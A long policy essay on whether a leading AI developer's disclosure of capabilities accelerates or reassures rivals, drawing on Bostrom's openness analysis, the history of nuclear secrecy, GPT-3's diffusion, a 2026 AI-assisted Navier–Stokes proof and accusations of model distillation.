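# Does Disclosing a Leading AI Project's Capabilities Accelerate Its Rivals or Reassure Them?

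## What can be disclosed, and how a rival might respond

The company or state leading in advanced artificial intelligence usually has a system that outsiders have never used. After training a new model, staff spend weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests, reducing the cost of running it and improving it on important tasks, and only employees have access during that time. *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, estimated that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the best publicly available ones.

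A company in that position can announce the model, publish its test scores, sell it, show it to a few governments or keep quiet. Competitors will act on whatever they learn or guess. Some people expect disclosure to speed those competitors up, while others expect silence to do so because a competitor who knows nothing prepares for the worst.

The *leading project* is the company or state programme with the most capable AI at the time, including unreleased systems. A *rival* is a competing company or state, and the difference often matters because states can use sabotage or force. *Disclosure* is any act or event through which a rival learns about the project, whether or not the project chose it.

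### Five things a rival can learn

A feasibility signal, the most limited kind of disclosure, gives rivals evidence that a goal can be reached but not the method for reaching it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) described an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that customers would not get for months. Competitors could learn from this that the feat was possible, but little about how to repeat it.

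Disclosing the method is a separate matter, and a developer can do it in part. In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) argued that research papers and data reveal less than source code does, because someone who has read the paper may still fail to reproduce the result without the right hyperparameters (settings that engineers fix before training). She suggested that a developer could even publish the code that defines a system's objective and withhold the code that pursues it.

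A rival may also learn how far ahead the leader is. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, anyone could still compare its scores with those of Opus 4.6, which the company had already released. A competitor that runs the same tests on its own system can work out where it stands, though the answer depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts the two models 3.3 percentage points apart on a set of graduate-level science questions and 55.3 points apart on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad. Public scores may also make lagging models look closer to the leader than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones by almost a factor of two.

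A company can also disclose how fast it is advancing, which is different from disclosing its position. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic allowed that estimate to be published but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, told a committee of the British parliament that the omitted material "could accelerate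 other AI developers".

Finally, a leader can disclose its intentions, including what it will build next, whether it would pause, who will share in the benefits, and whether it would use a lead against anyone. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Competitors learned something about the company's pace and plans, but not how capable its existing models were. Intentions are the hardest disclosures for a rival to check, because a company or government can change its mind without leaving evidence.

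### How the news travels

A project controls only some of the ways rivals learn about it. When it announces a model, rivals have to take its word for what the model can do. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. With a demonstration, rivals have something to examine. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of an unreleased Claude model, as Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. A release reveals much more, because rivals can probe the system themselves and study its answers.

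Leaks and detection can reveal a project's capabilities without its consent. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) revealed the existence of Claude Mythos from a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, searchable data store. The draft also contained the company's view that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, so readers learned of the capability and the warning together, at a time Anthropic had not chosen. A state can also detect a project's progress without any mistake by the leader, by watching data centres, chip purchases and hiring, or by breaking into a network. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI progress in other countries, partly to notice when a rival approaches a dangerous threshold.

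An AI project can let outsiders inspect it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a precedent from arms control, the access to missile sites that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other's inspectors in 1987. What a rival learns from an inspection depends on who the inspector is and what they may pass on.

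Leaks and detection are always possible, so a project's choice may be between telling rivals now and having them find out later. Secrecy does sometimes hold, though. According to the America First Policy Institute, even the US government has no insight into Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer gives up little or no competitive advantage by publishing what its competitors already know. The effect of any disclosure therefore depends on what the rival already knew or suspected.

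### What a rival can do about it

A company that finds itself behind can raise more money, buy more computing power or cut weeks from its safety testing. It can imitate the leader's method, hire the leader's staff or steal the model. It can also decide that the race is lost and turn to something else. Economists have long modelled how laggards in research races become discouraged, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews this literature. The company can also propose that both sides slow down. A state has all of these options and can also sabotage or attack the leading project.

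The same fact may lead one rival to slow down and another to speed up. News of a wide gap could persuade a start-up to quit and a foreign defence ministry to triple its budget. A rival can take news of a slowdown as an offer to cooperate or as a chance to gain ground. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours a pause in AI research, followed by negotiations, partly to "signal seriousness to China". *Who Can Say No?* warns, however, that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and leave the world no safer.

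### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers several kinds of openness and reaches different conclusions about them. He mainly distinguishes openness about science and source code from openness about capabilities, goals and plans. A project can tell the public what its systems do and how it plans to use them without publishing any algorithms.

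His long-run objection to sharing science and code is that it narrows the gaps between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more projects reach the frontier and the leader's margin shrinks.

Bostrom gave two reasons why a tight race matters for safety. First, the leader can no longer pause. Suppose some of the work needed to control a very advanced system takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A project with a year's lead can stop and do that work. A project with a month's lead would lose its place by stopping, possibly to a less careful team, and the more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Second, the leader loses the option of accepting a slower but safer system. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the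 unsafe one, a leader that is well ahead can accept the slowdown for a while, perhaps until its engineers find a way to avoid it or until it has arranged wider agreement. A leader in a close race could lose its lead by doing so.

Anything a project publishes long before the critical stage will probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. Bostrom considered a policy of starting open and closing later, but he noted that a policy the project can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

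He welcomed openness about goals and governance. Competitors have less reason to put speed ahead of safety if they expect to gain from someone else's success. He suggested ways to make that expectation reasonable, such as joint research ventures, cross-holdings of stock and pledges of collaboration.

Bostrom was less sure about openness on capabilities, and called its effect "mixed". If people know what AI can do and what developers expect next, society can plan, and funders can direct safety work to where the danger is. Governments can also see when and where to step in, which he thought made the nationalisation of leading projects more likely. But he also raised the possibility that "in some models" such openness worsens the race. Krakovna's summary, that Bostrom finds openness about strategic information likely beneficial, is more positive than his text. She counted forecasts and timelines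 as strategic information, whereas he put expectations of future progress in the mixed category along with capabilities.

Bostrom spent only a clause on the danger of revealing capabilities, and his argument about code does not by itself establish that danger. Sharing an algorithm directly makes competitors more equal, but news of a rival's high score does not improve anyone's own model and tightens the race only if those who hear it respond by spending more, hurrying, copying or stealing. His analysis leaves open whether they would.

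### Fear, promises and striking first

A rival state may respond with hostility even if the leading AI project means no harm, and international relations scholars have several terms for the reasons.

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a response. During the 1960s the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow. American planners worried that these would weaken their deterrent, so they put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union later did the same. The same dynamic can arise with AI, because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in other people's, and foreign governments can see the capability more easily than the purpose.

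A *commitment problem* arises when a rising power cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength against a rival. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Spartan fear of the growing power of Athens. Athens could have sworn to leave Sparta alone, but nobody could have held a stronger Athens to the oath. Candour helps less here than in a security dilemma, because the rival fears what the leader will be able to do later, and an accurate account of the leader's progress may confirm that fear.

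*Preventive action* is an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard case, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time. *Pre-emptive action* is meant to stop an attack that the side striking first believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians dispute how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Better information could prevent a pre-emptive strike by showing that no attack is coming, but it could also prompt a preventive one by showing how quickly the other side is gaining.

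### The position in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. The best models that anyone can download come from China and are some months behind. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If the companies did so, the deployment lag (the time between building a capability and outsiders being able to see it) could grow from months to years, and rivals would have to judge the leaders by announcements, leaks and inspections. Lifland thinks safety requires a slowdown of many years, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long.

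### The two arguments

One argument against disclosure is that it removes uncertainty that holds competitors back. They do not know whether a given goal is reachable or worth the money, and a leader that shows its results answers both questions. Those results also show competitors what works and thieves what is worth stealing. If the gap is small, everyone learns that one more push might win, so they spend more and test less, and the leader loses the time it needed to make its own system safe. Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Some states may fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Disclosure may give such a state a reason to attack and a deadline for doing so.

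The case for disclosure is that rivals know laboratories hold back their best systems, so they treat silence as concealment and race against the capabilities they imagine the leader has. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because nobody can match a slowdown they cannot see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means holding development to the speed of safety work, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Openness can also show an adversary that there are no secret computing clusters or training runs to worry about, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects this benefit from an American-led project under monitoring. A government that can see that nobody is making a sudden bid for dominance has less reason to race or to strike first.

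## Revealing that something can be done

A project that keeps its method secret can still help its rivals by showing them that the goal can be reached. This argument against disclosure has four premises: rivals doubt that anyone can reach the goal, seeing a success removes that doubt, the doubt was holding back their investment, and they would not soon have learned the truth some other way. If any of these is false, revealing a success helps rivals much less than the argument suggests.

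### When the news changes a decision

Suppose a rival is considering a programme that costs 10 and is worth 40 if the goal is reachable. The rival puts the chance of that at 20%. On average the programme is worth 8 (a fifth of 40), which is less than it costs, so the rival stays out. Then another project announces that it has reached the goal. The rival may suspect exaggeration, or think the leader had an advantage it lacks, but it now puts the chance at 90%. The programme is now worth 36 on average, so the rival enters.

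The tipping point is the cost divided by the value, which here is 25%. News of a success leads a rival to start only if it raises the rival's estimate from below that figure to above it. A rival that already put the chance at 80% valued the programme at 32 and had good reason to start before the announcement, so the news doesn't change its decision.

Someone else's success can also reduce what a rival gains by succeeding. If coming second is worth only 10, a rival with a 90% chance of success can expect 9 and stays out, since even certain success would be worth no more than the programme costs. This is roughly the position of a mathematician who hears that a colleague has proved a theorem, but not of a government whose enemy has acquired a new weapon, because having the weapon second may be worth nearly as much as having it first.

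Keeping a capability secret delays a rival only until the rival would have learned by other means that it is possible. If a leak or the rival's own experiments would have shown this in six months, secrecy delays the rival's start by at most six months.

### Physicists try to hide fission

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to keep this kind of news from Germany. He had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. That January he heard in New York that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons. Nobody yet knew whether each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei. If it did, the process could sustain itself and perhaps cause an explosion.

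Many of the best-qualified people thought a bomb unlikely. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that fission would release enough neutrons. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep the work secret. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that physicists could hide important results from military experts.

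Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, that they might have to withhold results and that a cable would follow if so. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's allies cabled Paris with a plan in which everyone would still send papers to the journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a Washington group that had done related work promised to cooperate.

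Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues expected someone else to publish if they did not. They also wanted money to develop nuclear power and thought that being second might cost them it. They doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A news release had even led them to believe, wrongly, that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5, so the published evidence was more encouraging than the facts.)

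Governments responded quickly. In Britain the physicist George Thomson warned the authorities and began experiments with uranium. In Germany three scientists wrote to two ministries, and one of them, Paul Harteck, predicted that the first country to use the discovery would have "an unsurpassable advantage". Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* dates the founding meeting of Germany's "Uranium Club" to 29 April, a week after the paper appeared. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

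So far the evidence supports the argument. Physicists had doubts, a published number removed much of the doubt, and official programmes followed. It is less clear that silence would have gained much time. The French imagined that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. Even so, that group reached its answer within weeks of the French, and the scientists in Germany who had discovered fission might well have made the measurement themselves before long.

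Secrecy worked better a year later, on a more technical question. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Carbon was the obvious candidate if it did not absorb too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side and Fermi agreed to withhold the result. German physicists later made their own measurement, got it wrong, and abandoned carbon for deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Soviet, French and British scientists also failed at first to take carbon seriously. Weart suggests that publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

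The two cases differ mostly in how easily others could find the answer. Two groups measured the neutrons from fission accurately enough within a few weeks. The carbon measurement was difficult, and a team that got it wrong had no published figure to check its result against. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. By the summer of 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, had arranged, without government involvement, for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them.

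### What the silence told Georgy Flyorov

Breit's censorship inadvertently alerted Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how Flyorov, then an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union resume its own research.

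Simple arithmetic shows why Flyorov's reasoning was good. Suppose he had previously put the chance of a secret American programme at 20%. If there was one, the journals would almost certainly fall silent. If there was none, the war might still have silenced them for other reasons, say one time in ten. Out of 100 cases, 20 would then have both a programme and silence, and 8 would have silence without a programme. After seeing the silence, Flyorov should therefore have put the chance of a programme at 20 in 28, or about 71%.

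The figures are invented, but the effect depends on the silence being new. American journals had printed a good deal about fission until 1940, so Flyorov could see the gap. If the field had been secret from the start, he would have had nothing to notice. A leader that withdraws information just as the work becomes promising can therefore disclose something by doing so, though the disclosure is weak. Flyorov could infer that the Americans took a bomb seriously, but not that they had found a way to build it.

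It is unclear whether his letter had much effect. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, it probably would not have been enough by itself, because Soviet intelligence had meanwhile supplied stronger evidence.

### Stalin hears that a bomb is possible

A British committee concluded in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take two or three years to build. A Soviet agent passed the committee's report to Moscow that October. The report was about as strong a sign of feasibility as a rival could get, but the Soviet government did nothing with it for almost a year. Holloway gives two reasons in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might exist in three years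 was a low priority. And the material from Soviet agents in Britain was so good that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected them of sending him disinformation.

A report of success removes doubt only if the rival believes it, and a secret report from a spy may be less persuasive than a public event. A rival may also be held back by something other than doubt. Soviet physicists already had grounds for thinking a bomb possible, but the country lacked people and money to spare. In an unpublished paper of 1941, two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They had relied on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, who recalled in his memoir that he had wondered whether to publish it.

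In September 1942, after receiving further intelligence about German work on the bomb, Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, read the British report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Yet the project stayed small. Holloway estimates that it employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945, and in May of that year Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. By then Soviet agents had supplied detailed descriptions of the American work, and they soon warned of the first test, giving a date that was wrong by a few days.

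On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima. On 20 August Stalin signed a decree that made the Soviet bomb project a crash programme, run by a special committee under Beria. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also dates the project's change in priority to Hiroshima. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

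Hiroshima is an imperfect example of a feasibility signal, because Stalin had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman had told him that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants later remembered Stalin saying that his own project would have to speed up. Hiroshima removed whatever doubt remained, and the bomb turned out to be more destructive than Soviet officials had expected. It also made having a bomb more valuable to Stalin. According to Holloway, he feared that Washington would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, though he did not expect an American attack soon. In the worked example, Hiroshima raised the 40 as well as the percentage. Keeping a successful test secret would have withheld only part of what motivated Stalin.

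### Route, design and time saved

Once the Soviet crash programme existed, it also drew on the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which the American government published days after Hiroshima. The New York Review of Books mentions the report among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between the possibilities. A newcomer has to decide which methods of producing bomb material to build factories for, and an account of what the Americans had built made that decision easier. The report's value was limited, though, because the Soviet Union was in such a hurry that it pursued every method at once, as the Americans had done.

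The design came from spies, above all from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Fuchs explained a problem that Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered, because they had no plutonium to study. Plutonium splits spontaneously so often that the bomb needs explosives to crush the metal inwards from all sides. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the American bomb. Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick. Even so, Khariton's team had to check everything themselves because they could not be sure Fuchs's account was reliable.

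The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes another source besides Fuchs. Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, and his role stayed hidden for 70 years.

The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies together saved Soviet scientists about two years. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had physicists good enough to proceed without the intelligence, though more slowly. Materials also mattered a great deal. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium, and Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Khariton had found in Germany saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If both estimates are right, that find saved about half as much time as all the spies did. Kurchatov had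 first aimed to finish a bomb in 1947, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The two-year estimate covers espionage. It is hard to estimate how much time the programme saved by knowing that a bomb would work, because Hiroshima also brought it money and labour. Some of the people who had built the American bomb thought the fundamentals would not stay secret anyway. One was Szilard, who had organised the secrecy of 1939. Near the end of the war, according to the CERN Courier, he and James Franck were prominent among the scientists who warned policymakers that many countries could build atomic bombs if they had the material.

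The hydrogen bomb shows the effect of a feasibility signal more clearly, because the design ideas that Fuchs had passed on turned out to be misleading. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended building such a bomb, but Beria did nothing. At the start of February 1950 American newspapers carried Truman's announcement that the United States would build one. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of the month. Truman's statement of intent was enough to prompt the decrees, even though the United States had not yet built a hydrogen bomb.

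Four years later Soviet aircraft collected radioactive debris from an American test in the Pacific. Soviet scientists could tell from the debris that the explosion was thermonuclear, though Holloway says they did not work out the design. They then found an equivalent design themselves and tested it in November 1955. That month Kurchatov and others wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. Holloway believes the American test of 1954 prompted the Soviet breakthrough. If he is right, knowing that someone else had achieved a very large explosion helped a capable team repeat the feat in about a year and a half without knowing the American method.

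### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In 2026 a rumour had a similar effect in days. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September it heard rumours that two of the problems had been solved, and it set a new internal model to work on all those still open. About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents working together found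 a solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents, and a computer check of the proof took another 17 hours.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the motive by saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes him and puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

The rumour was wrong, though it helped to bring about a real success. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they had not quite solved a Millennium problem. They had shown, with the help of AI models, that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force.

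An inaccurate rumour could have this effect partly because the attempt was cheap. If trying cost 1 instead of 10 in the earlier example, with success still worth 40, the tipping point would fall from 25% to 2.5%. A rival would then act on a vague report that it would ignore if it had to build factories first. OpenAI also didn't have to commit to the problem in the rumour, since it could try several and concentrate on whichever looked most promising.

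The low cost of the attempt also makes it hard to say how much the rumour mattered. OpenAI says it was also motivated by a jump in the performance of the new model, which it had been training only since 28 August. A company with a much stronger model and a few million dollars to spend might have tried the most famous problems in mathematics within weeks anyway. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI apparently already had a team working on Navier–Stokes when it heard about his work. The rumour may have had more effect on the timing and scale of the effort than on the decision to make it.

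Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI learned he was using a smooth outside force, an approach few others were taking, and then directed its effort there. He had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and asked whether the company had trained its model on them, though he said that he did not know and was accusing no one. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts over the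 previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Both teams built on published work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity alone does not show that one team took its method from the other.

How to classify the episode depends on whose account is right. OpenAI says it learned only that the thing could be done. Buckmaster says the news that reached the company also included the general approach, which would make the episode closer to what the Smyth Report gave Soviet scientists.

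The leak also hurried the people who were ahead. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer turning a barely readable machine-written proof into a proper paper, but they published early, and Buckmaster described one of the write-ups as "AI slop". Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in a comment quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions, since even a rumour can prompt a huge AI effort on a problem before those who began the work can finish it.

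Companies that build frontier models are in a different position from companies that use them to solve a known problem. OpenAI already had the model, the computing power and an exact statement of what it had to prove, and software could check the answer. A company that hears of a competitor's better model still has to obtain chips, run experiments and train a system over months, and a rumour doesn't shorten that work. People also easily remember the rumour that led to a famous proof and overlook any that companies ignored or chased without success. Above all, the leading developers were already spending enormous sums in the belief that more capable models were possible, so they resemble the rival that put the chance at 80% before it heard any news.

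## Whether disclosure helps rivals copy or steal

A company that already believes in its goal may still not know how to reach it, and a competitor's success can shorten its search. Suppose its engineers have ten ideas, one of which will work, and each takes a month to test. On average they will need five and a half months. If the leader publishes something that rules out all but two of the ideas, the average falls to a month and a half. If the leader publishes only a test score, the engineers can't rule out any ideas, but they learn that someone found a solution, which might keep them from giving up after several failures.

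Sometimes, though, a result reveals how it was achieved. If competitors know that the leader got a high score only by building a larger version of a familiar system, the score gives them reason to do the same.

### What GPT-3 showed other developers

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its design was similar to its predecessor's, but it had more than a hundred times as many parameters. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers obtained similar models. DeepMind built a better one, Gopher, within seven months, but delayed publishing it. Meta completed the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent collective, had also tried to copy it, without success.

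A lack of money and skill held the others back. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, and that Meta spent $6 million on its copy two years later, when chips were better and more of the software was free. He ranked access to computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Algorithms were a minor obstacle because developers had published most of the important ideas.

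He ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that sped developers up most, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but in his view they hadn't realized how useful such models were or how predictably they would improve with size. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed about six months to reach the same point, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, recalled that his new colleagues were already scaling up language models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

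This is the best evidence that news of a capability speeds up competitors who have the means to act on it. However, it rests on one researcher's reading of nine models, and competitors had other information besides the news. OpenAI's paper described the model's design and training, and customers could soon try the model themselves. The industry also needed to learn the main lesson, that scale works, only once.

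The paper also gave imitators scores to match. Rethink Priorities counted a copy as successful if its scores came within 2% of the original's on the same tests. Meta could make that comparison because OpenAI had published its scores. Published evaluations can also show a competitor which of a model's skills are worth copying, although if the model is on sale, the competitor can learn this by using it.

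### Training on a competitor's answers

Once a model is on sale, a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. The competitor chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and writes thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out. It then checks the answers, for instance by running the code, discards the bad ones, and trains a weaker "student" model on the rest.

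Training adjusts the student's parameters to make it more likely to produce what the teacher produced. For example, it might raise the probability the student gives to the teacher's next word from 5% to 60%. Over millions of words, the student learns to handle that kind of task as the teacher does. The engineers can also use the teacher to score the student's own answers, then train the student to produce answers that score highly.

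Distillation can use small amounts of material. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models. They also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation end up waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. A distilled model does not acquire all of the original's abilities, and its developer still needs plenty of computing power.

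Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which an announcement doesn't provide. OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it. Until the release, competitors could read o3's scores but had none of its answers to train on.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers focused on Claude's most distinctive skills, such as writing code and using other software. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so they bought it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

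Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. A competitor with the accounts and software in place can evidently respond to a release within a day, but in this case MiniMax could query the new model.

The American government made a similar accusation in April. In a White House memo, the science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba,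 StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had offered no evidence. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, but made no concrete commitment.

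There is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, since some have described doing so in research papers. The details of the official case are less certain. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says those two models were released in August and September 2025, so the agencies appear to have either the models or the period wrong.

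The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

### How far behind the open models are

People usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) counts the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored as high. In June 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best closed model scored 60.

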